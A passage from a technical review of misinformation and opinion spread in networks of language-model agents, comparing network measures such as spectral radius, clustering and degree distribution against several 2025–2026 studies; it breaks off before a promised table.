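Removing links never raises R, but agents also need links to compare answers. Niu and colleagues measure this need with a majority vote. Each agent has a private answer and receives one from each neighbour. All the answers are independent and equally likely to be correct, and the agent adopts the majority answer, breaking ties at random.

In their example, each private answer has a 65% chance of being correct and the target is 90%. A majority vote is correct 88.7% of the time with 15 answers and 90.1% with 17. Sixteen answers do no better than 15, because the extra one matters only by creating or breaking ties. An agent already has its own answer, so it needs at least 16 neighbours.

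This requirement sets a minimum for R. If every agent has at least 16 links, the spectral radius must be at least 16, because it is never below the mean degree. A network in which every agent has exactly 16 links reaches this minimum, so it is the safest network that meets the accuracy target. The table shows the case of 32 agents with an exposure per link of 0.12.

| Chance of adoption, q | Spectral radius must stay below | R with 16 links each | Equal degrees that meet both demands |
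|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 25 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | 1.28 | None |

When q is 1/6, the claim does not multiply even on a complete graph. When q is 1/3, the agents can have too many links as well as too few. Once q reaches about 0.52, no network can meet both requirements.

This gives moderate sparsity a precise meaning, but the range depends on numbers that Niu and colleagues present only as an illustration. The majority vote probably also exaggerates how much the links improve accuracy. Agents running the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their answers are not independent.

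In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models on common-sense reasoning, factual questions and moral judgement. Without misinformation, taking the majority of three separate answers changed accuracy by at most four percentage points compared with a single answer, and letting three agents debate changed it by at most another four. If answers were independent and each had a 75% chance of being correct, a majority of three would be correct 84% of the time, a gain of nine points.

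Their main experiment varied how many of the three debating agents read a false passage. They compared each debate with a majority vote of three separate answers, with the same number coming from a model that had read the passage. With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral judgement, it was 7 to 12 points worse when the debaters also decided by voting. The links seem to have done some harm here, because they let a lone misinformed agent persuade others that would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points better than the vote.

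The model of Niu and colleagues also has a weakness. Its links carry the false claim but not the arguments against it, so an agent's rates of rejection and correction don't depend on how many well-informed neighbours it has. This would make a complete graph the most dangerous network, but in the NetSafe experiment with one misinforming agent, the complete graph was the second-safest on facts.

Becker and colleagues also found that correct information sometimes spreads more easily than false information. On the common-sense questions, giving one of three agents a true passage produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three. Giving one agent a false passage produced only 25% to 28% of the damage of giving it to all three. The difference was smaller on factual questions, where one model showed no difference. When correct information does spread more easily, an extra link may do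 more to correct errors than to spread them.

Speaking order also mattered. The other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. Because all three agents heard one another, measures computed from their links, such as degree, closeness and eigenvector centrality, were the same for each agent and cannot predict this difference.

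### Exposure per link and fixed budgets

The formula R = q × t × ρ assumes that each link carries the same exposure no matter how many other links the sender has, so an agent with 30 recipients causes 3.75 times as much exposure as one with eight. Adding links therefore raises R.

Niu and colleagues also consider senders that divide a fixed total exposure, b, equally among their recipients. If every agent has k links, each link carries b/k, and R = q × (b/k) × k = q × b, so R does not depend on the number of links.

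They prove that this holds for any network, including one with hubs or one-way links, as long as every agent has at least one recipient and all agents are equally easy to persuade. Dividing each sender's links by its number of recipients gives a table of non-negative numbers whose columns each add up to 1. Such a table always has a spectral radius of 1, so R does not depend on how the links are arranged.

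They simulated both cases with 32 agents, each with 8 to 30 links, and ran 21,000 simulations in total. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents spread the claim. The fixed budget was 1.8, split evenly across an agent's links, so each link had an exposure of 0.225 with eight recipients and 0.06 with 30.

| Exposure | q | Links per agent | R | Runs with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
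| 0.12 per link | 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
| 0.12 per link | 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
| 0.12 per link | 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| 0.12 per link | 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |
| 1.8 per sender | 2/3 | 8 to 30 | 1.20 | 15.8% to 28.2% |

In the simulations, R was a useful but incomplete predictor. Outbreaks generally became more common as R rose, but there was no sudden jump at 1. With the fixed budget, R was 1.20 at every degree, yet the chance of an outbreak varied by a factor of almost two, too much to be noise with 500 runs per degree. R describes only the start of an outbreak. The claim soon reaches agents that have already heard it, and how soon depends on how the links are arranged.

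Whether density affects the threshold therefore depends on how the agents communicate. An agent that copies its answer to every recipient has no fixed budget, because the thirtieth recipient gets the same text as the first. But recipients may have something like a budget, since each message is a smaller part of what they read when they have more neighbours. If every recipient divides a fixed amount of attention equally among its incoming messages, each row of the table, rather than each column, adds up to a constant, and R again does not depend on density.

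Real agents may fall between these cases. Xie and colleagues estimated the lowest chance of transmission in the decentralized network, where agents hear from many others, as one would expect if messages compete for attention. The chance was 0.67 in the centralized network, which fell between the decentralized network and the layered chain. Four structures are too few to establish this pattern, but Baumann and Starnini also found that an agent's response depends on how many contacts it has.

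Cost is another reason developers often limit the number of messages. In a complete graph of 32 agents, each round requires 992 messages. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) proposes letting each agent receive at most k messages per round, so that the total grows in proportion to the number of agents rather than its square. With a limit of 16, the 32 agents would exchange at most 512 messages per round.

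Such a limit also curbs the spread of false claims, at least in theory. The spectral radius cannot exceed the largest number of messages that any agent receives, so R cannot exceed q × t × k. Unlike a fixed budget, the limit does not weaken the messages that get through, so raising it from 16 to 24 would still raise the maximum R by half.

### A test with displayed reliabilities

Niu and colleagues also tested the effect of extra links on a real model, xAI's grok-4.3. Six agents answered 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. The agents formed a cycle with two links each, a denser ring with four links each, or a complete graph with five. One agent, the seed, started with a false answer. Each of the others had a correct private source, and every agent that adopted the false answer passed it to its neighbours.

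For each of the 36 questions, the researchers recorded how many of the seed's neighbours adopted the answer. They followed 12 of the questions until the answer stopped spreading.

| Links per agent | Neighbours persuaded by the seed | Share of exposed neighbours persuaded | Share of the other five agents ever persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
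| 5 | 1.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The number of persuaded neighbours rose in exact proportion to degree. Extra links spread the seed's answer to more agents but did not change how likely each agent was to accept it. This matches the assumption that exposure per link is constant.

However, the experiment was set up so that this would happen if the model simply chose the source with the higher stated reliability. The prompt gave each agent's private source a reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90, and every false report from a neighbour a reliability of 0.80. The model followed this rule in all 420 decisions and answered "unsure" when the two numbers were equal. Only agents whose private source was rated 0.74 or 0.78 could therefore adopt the false answer.

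Every number in the table follows from this rule. In a complete graph, the seed persuades both of these agents, or only one if the seed is itself one of the two. The seed had each of the six reliabilities equally often, so it persuades an average of (4 × 2 + 2 × 1)/6, or 1.667, agents. Total reach stopped rising at 0.333 because no more agents could be persuaded, not because four links per agent is a natural limit. The result confirms the mechanism in the model, but it does not show how easily agents adopt false claims when they are not given reliabilities to compare.

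The positions of the two persuadable agents also affected the result. The published averages match a cycle in which the two are neighbours, so a claim that reaches one can pass to the other. Placing them on opposite sides would have lowered the average reach from 0.200 to 0.133 without changing the network's degree, distance, clustering or spectral radius.

### Thresholds in two other models

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, reports a similar growth factor for six agents running a mix of GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. When the agents were under attack, the factor was 0.86 in a ring, 1.13 in a complete graph and 1.21 in a network with hubs. The average cascade size rose in the same order, from 2.1 to 4.8 to 5.6.

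These results appear to support a threshold at 1, but the growth factor has several problems. Jamshidi calculates it by adding up the influence each agent receives and averaging the totals, instead of taking the largest eigenvalue. If every link had the same chance of transmission, the factor would be proportional to mean degree and would miss the extra growth that hubs cause. No six-agent network could then have a higher value than a complete graph. The network with hubs does, so its links must have had a higher average chance of transmission than those in the complete graph. The formula for that chance includes a term for structural influence, so part of the hub effect may be an assumption of the model.

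The threshold also fails in the ring, where the growth factor is 0.86. False claims should become rarer at that value, but their share grew by 18% from the first round to the last. Other published values also make little sense. A single agent has a growth factor of 0.34, although it has no other agent to pass a claim to. In the tests of stronger attacks, two of the average cascade sizes are 6.8 and 7.6, which cannot be counts of agents because the system has only six. Jamshidi's figures are therefore weak evidence for either the threshold or the ranking of the networks.

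*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) applies a threshold to preferences instead of false claims. Three agents running a DeepSeek model judged one another's work, and each responded to the verdicts by changing how often it used strategies such as step-by-step reasoning. Liu recorded how far each agent's choice of strategies shifted after 20 rounds of judgement by another agent. The resulting table had a spectral radius of 1.39, and Liu concludes that preferences fade in a chain but build up when all three agents judge one another.

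The threshold of 1 does not test this conclusion. Liu gives each agent an influence of 1 on itself, so any mutual influence, however weak, puts the spectral radius above 1. Liu acknowledges this and suggests looking at the excess over 1 instead. But when coin flips replaced the judges, the spectral radius was about 1.19, so roughly half of the excess could come from random drift.

The evidence for a difference between the two structures is also weak. For the chain, Liu multiplied three shifts that were each well below 1, so the product was bound to be small (0.0126 on average). The third shift was from the last agent back to the first, which made the chain a loop. For the complete graph, Liu used a different measure, the diversity of each agent's strategies, which fell by only 0.9% to 1.6%.

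### Conversations without loops

The spectral radius cannot explain the results of Shen and colleagues. Their agents write only to agents later in the order, so the networks have no loops, and the spectral radius and R are zero in all of them. Yet an error flipped the final answer more often in networks with more links.

The number of routes does change. In the six-agent chain, an error from the first agent can reach the last by only one route. In the complete graph, it can pass through or skip each of the four agents in between, which gives 2⁴, or 16, routes. When messages pass through the network only a few times, counting routes is more informative than calculating a long-run growth rate.

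Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, base a prediction on this principle. They treat every response as a separate node, so an agent that speaks in three rounds becomes three nodes, and any finite conversation becomes a network without loops. They then run each question with and without an inserted error and measure how much the error changes what each agent receives and produces.

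These measurements give every link a strength. If W is the table of these strengths, the effects along routes of one link are in W, those along routes of two links are in W², and so on. The total effect comes from the sum

S = I + W + W² + … + W^L

where I stands for the effect at the starting node and L is the number of links in the longest route. The sum always ends because no route can be longer than L, so the method needs no threshold.

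Yu, Lu and colleagues tested the method with three Qwen models and six arrangements, including a sequence, a debate, a hierarchy and a mesh. They used it to rank the test conditions by how much an inserted error would change the final output. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured rankings, compared with 0.47 for direct regression. The method therefore predicted spread well in these tests by combining the links with the agents' measured responses.

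It does not show that the links alone would be enough, because the researchers estimated the strengths separately for each arrangement and then made predictions for new questions in the same arrangement. Predicting spread in a new network would require strengths that stay the same when the links change, and the estimates by Xie and colleagues suggest they may not.

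## Eight networks chosen for their centrality and clustering

Removing links changes density, distance and clustering together. The measures are easier to compare if every agent has the same number of links and only who is linked to whom varies. For *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) built eight such networks of 100 agents, with 19 links per agent. Each network was designed to make one property, such as clustering or betweenness, as high or as low as possible. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also tested a complete graph and a lattice, in which agents link only to their nearest neighbours.

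The experiment measured opinion change and agreement, not the spread of a known falsehood. The agents ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, and were asked whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. They answered yes or no, and neither answer is false.

### How the agents changed their answers

At each step, the program picked one agent at random. The agent's prompt contained the question, its previous answer, and the percentages of its contacts that agreed and disagreed with it. The model then answered "Yes" or "No". Agents saw no arguments from one another. At the start, 20 randomly placed agents held one answer and the remaining 80 held the other. A run ended when all 100 agreed or after 25 rounds of 100 updates. Each network had ten runs from each starting point.

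Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had already tested how a single agent responds to ten simulated peers. As more of them disagreed, the agent's chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve, staying low at first and then rising steeply. For this question, the agent had an even chance of switching from Yes to No when 55% of peers disagreed, but from No to Yes only when 95% did. GPT-4o-mini usually switched at 40% to 50% disagreement, so networks of that model might behave very differently.

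When the minority said Yes, all ten networks reached agreement in every run, in about four to five rounds. Network structure hardly mattered, but this test could not have revealed much of a difference. Even if every minority agent switched the first time it was picked, random selection would take an average of 3.6 rounds to pick all 20.

Network structure mattered much more when the minority said No. The table gives each network's average measures and the share of runs that reached agreement from this starting point. "Peak" means the agent with the highest value, and constraint measures how connected an agent's contacts are to one another. A dash means the paper shows that result only in a chart.

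| Network | Diameter | Closeness | Betweenness | Clustering | Constraint | Runs in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0% |
| Highest peak closeness | 3 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.07 | – |
| Lowest peak closeness | 3 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.07 | – |
| Lowest mean betweenness | 2 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.07 | – |
| Lowest mean clustering | 3 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | – |
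| Highest peak betweenness | 4 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 40% |
| Highest mean clustering | 7 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Highest mean betweenness | 6 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 50% |
| Most varied constraint | 5 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0% |
| Lattice | 6 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 100% |

The lattice reached agreement fastest, in an average of 4.8 rounds. The two networks with high betweenness averaged more than 14 rounds, which understates how slow they were because the average excludes runs that never reached agreement. Ten runs per network are too few to rank the networks precisely. Agreement rates of 40% and 50% differ by only one run, and a network that reached agreement a quarter of the time would fail in all ten runs in about 6% of experiments.

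The single-agent thresholds explain why the complete graph never reached agreement. Each No agent had 80 Yes agents among its 99 contacts, or 81% disagreement, short of the 95% needed to switch. Each Yes agent faced only 20% disagreement, so neither group was likely to switch. In their discussion of the networks, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert write that Yes is the harder answer to overturn, but their thresholds for this question and the results of these runs both suggest that No is harder.

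The lattice result is harder to explain, because its No agents also faced an average of 81% disagreement yet switched almost as fast as random selection allowed. Chance variation explains a little of this speed. With 19 contacts, about 7% of No agents would have at least 18 Yes contacts and so be near the threshold. As these agents switched, they would push their neighbours closer to it, but this process should take much longer than 4.8 rounds.

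### Clustering or distance

The network with the most clustering (0.98) has a diameter of 7 and a closeness of 0.26. The one with the least (0.01) has a diameter of 3 and a closeness of 0.55. If agents reach agreement more slowly in the first network, the cause could be its clustering or its longer distances.

This problem affects the whole set, since clustering and closeness have a correlation of −0.97 across the nine networks other than the complete graph. A statistical model could include both, but the standard error of each estimated effect would be about four times as large as if the two measures were uncorrelated. Making up for that would take about 17 times as many networks.

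The correlation is partly unavoidable when every agent has 19 links. If all of an agent's contacts are linked to one another, the agent and its contacts form a closed group of 20. A clustering of 0.98 therefore means the network is close to five separate groups with a few links between them, which makes most distances long. For an agent to reach everyone in two steps, its contacts must use most of their links to reach new agents, which leaves few to form triangles.

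The other columns add little information. A shortest path of d links passes through d − 1 agents on the way, so mean betweenness follows directly from the mean distance ℓ:

mean betweenness = (ℓ − 1)/(n − 2)

Here n is the number of agents, and betweenness is measured as a share of pairs, not a count. By this formula, the network with the highest mean betweenness must also have the longest mean distance. In the table, the most clustered network has a higher mean betweenness and a longer mean distance than the network designed for high betweenness, so that design did not achieve its aim. The two networks designed for the highest and lowest peak closeness are almost identical in every column.

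Comparing the lattice with the network with the highest peak betweenness partly avoids the problem, because both have an average clustering of 0.73. The lattice has slightly longer distances, but it reached agreement in every run, while the other network did so in only 40%. Neither average clustering nor average distance explains the difference.

How evenly the agents are placed is a more likely explanation than constraint. Every agent in a lattice has much the same position, while the other network was designed to route as many shortest paths as possible through one agent. The averages in the table don't show this difference. Constraint is reported as 0.08 for the lattice and 0.15 for the other network, but the lattice's figure must be wrong. An average that low is impossible with a clustering of 0.73 and about 19 links per agent, which is what the lattice's closeness implies. The true value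 would be at least 0.15, no lower than the other network's.

The complete graph has both maximum clustering and minimum distance, so adding it nearly eliminates the correlation between the two. But its agents have 99 links each instead of 19, so the number of links becomes a third possible cause of differences in spread. It is better to start with a lattice and move the ends of a few links at random. This sharply shortens distances but keeps most triangles, so researchers can vary distance while clustering stays nearly constant.

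### Efficient and inefficient networks

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert class the first five networks in the table as efficient and decentralized, and the last five as inefficient and centralized. They expected decentralized networks to reach agreement more reliably and often faster.

They took the ten networks and their measures from Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*. The division into efficient and inefficient networks also comes from that paper rather than from their own results. Closeness matches this division well, at 0.55 or more in every efficient network and 0.37 or less in every inefficient one. But the division discards the differences within each group, so it works as another structure label that corresponds to a cut-off on closeness.

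"Centralized" is a worse description. Centralization depends on how unequal the agents' positions are, and positions in a lattice are nearly equal, so it is among the least centralized networks possible. The label also predicted the results poorly. With a No minority, the efficient complete graph never reached agreement, while the inefficient lattice always did.

Barkoczi and Galesic had already found that efficient networks can do better or worse than inefficient ones, depending on how agents copy each other. They simulated 100 simple problem-solvers, not language models, on the same ten networks. On complex problems, efficient networks found better solutions when agents copied the most common solution among three contacts, but inefficient networks did better when agents copied the best of the three. Larger diameter and higher clustering were each associated with better solutions under one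 copying rule and worse solutions under the other.

Experiments with people have also produced conflicting results. Inefficient networks outperformed efficient ones in every trial of the data science competition in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, but efficient networks did better in an earlier experiment. *Copy or collaborate?* suggests that the results conflict partly because of what people exchange, since working together on a solution differs from copying it.

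Mehdizadeh and Hilbert use complex contagion to explain why some structures should delay agreement. In their account, high clustering traps information locally because agents in a close group keep reinforcing one another. The most clustered network fits this account. A No agent there needs about 18 of its 19 contacts to say Yes before it switches, so any three No agents who are all linked will usually keep saying No. Each closed group of 20 has four No agents on average, so agreement in all five groups is very unlikely.

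The same reasoning fails for the lattice. With 20 No agents among 100, three of them will almost certainly be close enough to be linked, but the lattice reached agreement every time. The explanation also assumes that clustering caused the failures, but the effects of clustering and distance can't be separated in these networks. The S-shaped response is evidence that agents need reinforcement, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert leave a proper study of complex contagion to future work.

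### Delay and distortion

Long paths can delay a claim, because every extra link takes another message, and distort it, because every agent that passes it on may change it. An experiment that records only how long all the agents take to agree cannot detect distortion. Distortion could not occur in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, because the program gave each agent an exact count of its contacts' answers.

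In *A Mathematical Framework for Misinformation Propagation in Complex Networks*, Sur, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025) model only distortion. They define misinformation as the difference between the true state of a network and the state each agent perceives. Their theory covers networks in general, and they did not test it on language-model agents.

Each agent has a number, and the others learn it through the shortest path. Every link adds a small error of 1/(n − 1), which is positive with probability r and negative otherwise. If u of the d errors on a path are positive, the agent at the far end perceives

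perceived value = true value + (2u − d)/(n − 1)

When positive and negative errors are equally likely, they partly cancel, and the typical error grows with the square root of distance, so it doubles from one link to four. When errors tend to go in one direction, the average error grows in proportion to distance, so it quadruples over the same range. The model does not represent time, so a longer path makes information less accurate but does not delay it.

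In simulations with 5,000 agents, regular lattices produced the most distortion except when agents had very many links. Small-world networks, which are lattices with some links moved at random, produced the least when agents had roughly 40 to 260 links, and scale-free networks produced the least outside that range. Sur and colleagues contrast this with research on spreading, in which hubs carry both information and errors quickly. A hub shortens paths, which reduces both distortion and delay, so the same network can spread a false claim faster and more accurately.

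The ranking of a complete graph depends on how the model counts small errors. When all agents have the same true value, every piece of information that travels one link counts as wrong under the exact formula, because a single error has nothing to cancel it. The complete graph therefore has the most misinformation possible. The simulations group values into intervals about two errors wide, so single errors are not counted and the complete graph has almost no misinformation.

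The framework also allows each piece of information only one route, but agents often compare several versions of it. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, show how much this can matter. Agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, updated a record containing a number, a letter and a level over 12 steps. They kept no memory between steps, so an error could survive only in the record they passed on.

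In a chain, one agent made each update. In a star, four agents proposed updates and a judge combined them. In a mesh, four agents criticised one another's proposals and then voted. The total error over the 12 steps averaged 2,094 in the chain, 1,241 in the mesh and 1,184 in the star. Every arrangement had 12 steps, so a longer sequence cannot explain the chain's larger error. Parks and Alharthi attribute it to the lack of comparison. Averaging four independent errors should halve their typical size, and the error was 41% lower in the mesh and 43% lower in the star than in the chain.

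Distortion also depends on the content. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) tested a three-agent writing team in which the planner received an instruction favouring a particular value, such as national security. The drafter and reviser never saw the instruction, but its effect weakened by at most 0.11 points on a rating scale by the end. The study measured a shift in values, not belief in a false claim, but it shows that content can pass through several agents almost unchanged.

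*Simulating Misinformation Propagation in Social Networks using Large Language Models* (2025) measures distortion in articles by having agents with different personas rewrite a text in turn, while an auditor scores how far each version departs from the facts. The study then averages the scores along the chain to describe it as a whole, but only the separate scores can show whether distortion grows with each rewrite or happens mostly in the first one.

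### Labels and measures in the same model

Parks and Alharthi also tested three measures as predictors, each computed from a table that adds up direct and indirect influence between agents. One measure correctly ranked the three arrangements by how much a disturbance changed the final answer. Another partly matched how quickly the agents converged. The third, the spectral radius, predicted the lowest risk of error for the chain, which had the highest. Parks and Alharthi acknowledge that ranking only three arrangements gives almost no statistical power.

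A direct comparison of structure labels and network measures would include both in one statistical model and test how well the model predicts spread on networks not used to fit it. A limited search of preprints found no such study.

The closest work is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which predicts how well agent systems perform. It compares four predictive models on 260 configurations, testing each model on configurations left out of its fitting. A model using only the language model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36.0% of the variation in performance. Adding measures of coordination, such as message density and duplicated work, raised this to 36.3%, and the full model, which includes many interactions between factors, reached 37.3%. These gains are too small to mean much, because the full model's result had a standard deviation of 17 percentage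 points across test groups.

These five coordination measures also add no information beyond the architecture labels, because the researchers assigned each measure a single value per architecture, such as a message density of 0.39 for every centralized system. The measures therefore cannot explain any difference between two systems with the same label. The paper states that its model outperforms one that uses labels alone, but the published comparison does not include a labels-only model.

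## Shared posts in networks of a thousand agents

Predicting spread in a new network requires a description of the agents that still holds when their links change. Baumann and Starnini sought such a description by testing a single agent before building any network. They repeatedly asked a model whether it would share a post, varying how many contacts the model had and how many of them supported the post. They used the answers to calculate how far the post would spread among 1,000 such agents, then compared the result with simulations in which the model made every decision.

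The four posts were political opinions: "Migration must be limited," "Migration must be stopped," "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun."

### How the simulation worked

Every agent ran on Mistral 7B, a small model with public weights. Two of the networks were Erdős–Rényi random graphs, with mean degrees of 2 and 5. The third was a scale-free network in which each new agent linked to three existing ones, giving a mean degree of almost 6. The scale-free network and the denser random network therefore had similar density, but degree varied much more between agents in the scale-free network.

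Each run started with randomly chosen seed agents that already shared the post. In each round, an agent decided whether to share the post only if the number of its contacts sharing it had risen. The agent saw the post and how many of its contacts supported the post (m of k), then answered yes or no.

An agent that said no was asked again each time another of its contacts shared the post. Once an agent said yes, it kept sharing until the run ended, which happened when a round added no new sharers. Baumann and Starnini ran 100 cascades for each combination of post, network and number of seeds. They call a cascade global if it reaches at least half of the agents, and the tipping point is the fraction of seeds at which cascades become global.

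Reaching half of the agents is harder on the sparse random network. With a mean degree of 2, about 14% of agents have no contacts, and only about 80% belong to the largest connected part. A post that starts with a few seeds therefore cannot reach much more than 80% of the agents.

### One agent's response

The response function, f(m, k), is the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. Baumann and Starnini estimated it from 200 queries for each pair of m and k. They covered 147 values of k between 1 and 155, including every degree in their networks, which took about two million queries per post.

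Whether an agent shares a post depends on more than the fraction of its contacts sharing it. An agent with 2 sharers among 10 contacts shares the post at most 1% of the time, while an agent with 20 sharers among 100 contacts shares it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

Agents with more contacts need more sharers before they are likely to share a post, though not proportionally more, so a fixed count does not describe the response either. An agent with 20 contacts becomes more likely than not to share once 28% to 34% of them have shared, or about six or seven contacts. With 152 contacts, the figure is 8% to 12%, or 12 to 18 contacts.

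The curves sometimes dip for agents with many contacts, meaning that one more sharer makes these agents slightly less likely to share. This may partly reflect how the model handles particular numbers in a prompt, rather than anything like social pressure.

The content of the post matters most when an agent has few contacts. If one of three contacts has shared the post, the agent shares the gun-rights post 82% of the time, but each of the other three posts at most 23% of the time. When an agent has 20 contacts, the fraction of them that must share a post before the agent does is similar for all four posts.

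### From one agent to the whole network

The calculation starts with repeated exposure. An agent with m sharing contacts has had m chances to say yes, so the probability that it has shared by then is one minus the probability that it refused every time:

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

Suppose an agent with three contacts shares with probability 0.2 at the first exposure, 0.5 at the second and 0.75 at the third. F is then 0.2 after one exposure, 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 after two, and 0.9 after three.

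Repeated exposure makes hubs much more likely to share early. If each exposure had a 5% chance of making an agent share, an agent with 10 contacts would have a 10% chance of having shared after a fifth of its contacts had. At the same fraction, an agent with 100 contacts would have had 20 exposures and a 64% chance of having shared. Some of the hubs' readiness to share therefore comes from asking agents again at every exposure. A platform that showed each post only once could produce a very different cascade from the same f.

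The next quantity is a, the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that shares. That agent may be a seed. If not, its other k − 1 contacts must have persuaded it, and each of them is also a sharer with probability a. This gives an equation with a on both sides:

a = s + (1 − s) × Σ wₖ A(k, a)

Here s is the share of seeds, and wₖ is the fraction of links that lead to an agent of degree k. A(k, a) is the average of F(m, k) when each of the k − 1 other contacts shares with probability a.

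The equation can be solved by starting with a = 0 and repeatedly putting the result back into the right-hand side. In the example, if every agent has three contacts and 10% are seeds, a goes from 0 to 0.10, then 0.138, then 0.153, and settles at about 0.164.

The final share of agents that have shared the post follows from a similar formula:

final share = s + (1 − s) × Σ pₖ H(k, a)

The fraction of agents with degree k is pₖ, and H(k, a) averages F(m, k) over all k contacts instead of k − 1. In the example, the post spreads from 10% of agents to about 20%.

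Tipping points also come from the equation for a. It can have several solutions, and the cascade stops at the lowest one. As the share of seeds rises, this lowest solution can disappear, and the cascade then continues to a much higher one. One extra seed can therefore turn a small cascade into one that covers most of the network.

These formulas use only the network's degree distribution (the share of agents with each degree), not distance, clustering or centrality. The method assumes that the network has few short loops and that neighbours' degrees are unrelated. Both assumptions are nearly true of all three networks here.

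The calculation closely matched the simulations, including whether a post tipped and at what share of seeds, although the post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted. Part of this match was guaranteed because each answer depended only on the post, m and k. Drawing answers at random from f must therefore give the same cascades as querying the model, apart from sampling error. The more informative result is that the degree distribution could replace the full table of links.

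For networks like these, a precise enough label works as well as a measure. "Random network" alone is too vague, but "Erdős–Rényi with mean degree 5" determines the whole degree distribution, which is all the calculation needs.

### No network is the riskiest for every post

The table shows how often an agent shares after one contact has done so, and the calculated tipping point on each network.

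| Post | One of two contacts shares | One of three contacts shares | Sparse random | Denser random | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 41% | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Migration must be stopped | 4% | 2% | Above 30% or none | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| The police should be defunded | 69% | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Everybody should have the right to own a gun | 100% | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

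Three of the posts tip most easily on the scale-free network and least easily on the sparse random one. But the gun-rights post tips most easily on the sparse network, where 16 seeds among 1,000 agents are enough for it to reach about 73% of them, which is most of what a small number of seeds could reach. In the simulations with the model itself, this post also tipped more easily on the sparse network than on the denser one, with tipping points of about 3% and 6%.

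The exception comes from agents with two or three contacts. A small seed can grow only if single exposures often succeed. The average number of further sharers that one new sharer produces in this way is

Σ wₖ × (k − 1) × f(1, k)

This plays the same role as the growth factor R of Niu and colleagues, but it leaves out the contact that passed the post on. On the sparse network, it is 0.79 for the gun-rights post and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the others. When the value is below 1, the chain of shares from a single seed would usually die out. At 0.79, however, each seed adds several sharers before its chain ends, so a few seeds can produce enough double exposures to make the post spread widely.

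Extra links protect against the gun-rights post because a single sharer becomes much less persuasive as an agent's number of contacts grows. The published value of 0.79 implies that one sharer among four contacts persuades an agent at most about 16% of the time, compared with 82% for one among three. On the sparse network, 54% of links lead to an agent with two or three contacts, but only 12% do on the denser random network.

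No single network measure could have ordered the networks correctly for every post. The sparse network is lowest and the scale-free network highest in density, mean degree, degree heterogeneity and spectral radius. This order is correct for three posts but wrong for the gun-rights post. The label "random" does not predict the gun-rights order either, because one random network ranks above the scale-free network and the other ranks below it.

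The ranking of the posts by how easily they tip also depends on the network. The police post tips more easily than "Migration must be limited" on the sparse network, but less easily on the other two. No post can therefore be called the most contagious in general, although the gun-rights post ranked first on all three networks.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the network. Replacing "limited" with "stopped" roughly doubles the tipping point on both the denser random network and the scale-free one. Baumann and Starnini did not test whether the gun-rights post would still stand out if they reworded it.

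### What a single response curve gets wrong

Measuring f for every degree is expensive, because the number of queries grows with the square of the largest degree. Earlier studies needed far fewer queries because every agent in their experiments saw the whole group. In De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, agents repeatedly chose between two arbitrary options after seeing everyone else's choice. For nearly all of the models, the chance of choosing the first option approximately followed

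P = ½ × [1 + tanh(βx)]

where x is the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second, and tanh is a function that rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. For most models, it weakened as large groups grew larger.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extended this formula to real opinions by replacing x with x + h, where h is the model's bias towards one side. They fitted it to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The fitted values correctly separated the pairs where a group kept a majority opinion against the model's bias from those where it returned to the favoured opinion. A single number, h, could therefore represent content in the prediction, at least when every agent saw the same group.

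Baumann and Starnini describe their result as consistent with majority-following weakening in larger groups, but the two findings are similar only in that size matters. A smaller β flattens the curve but leaves its midpoint at an even split. In Baumann and Starnini's data, the midpoint moves from about 30% of contacts for an agent with 20 contacts to about 10% for an agent with 152.

They tested the effect of giving every agent the same response curve in a calculation. The table shows the resulting error in the final share of agents sharing a post, averaged over the four posts, the three networks and seed sizes from 0.5% to 30% of agents.

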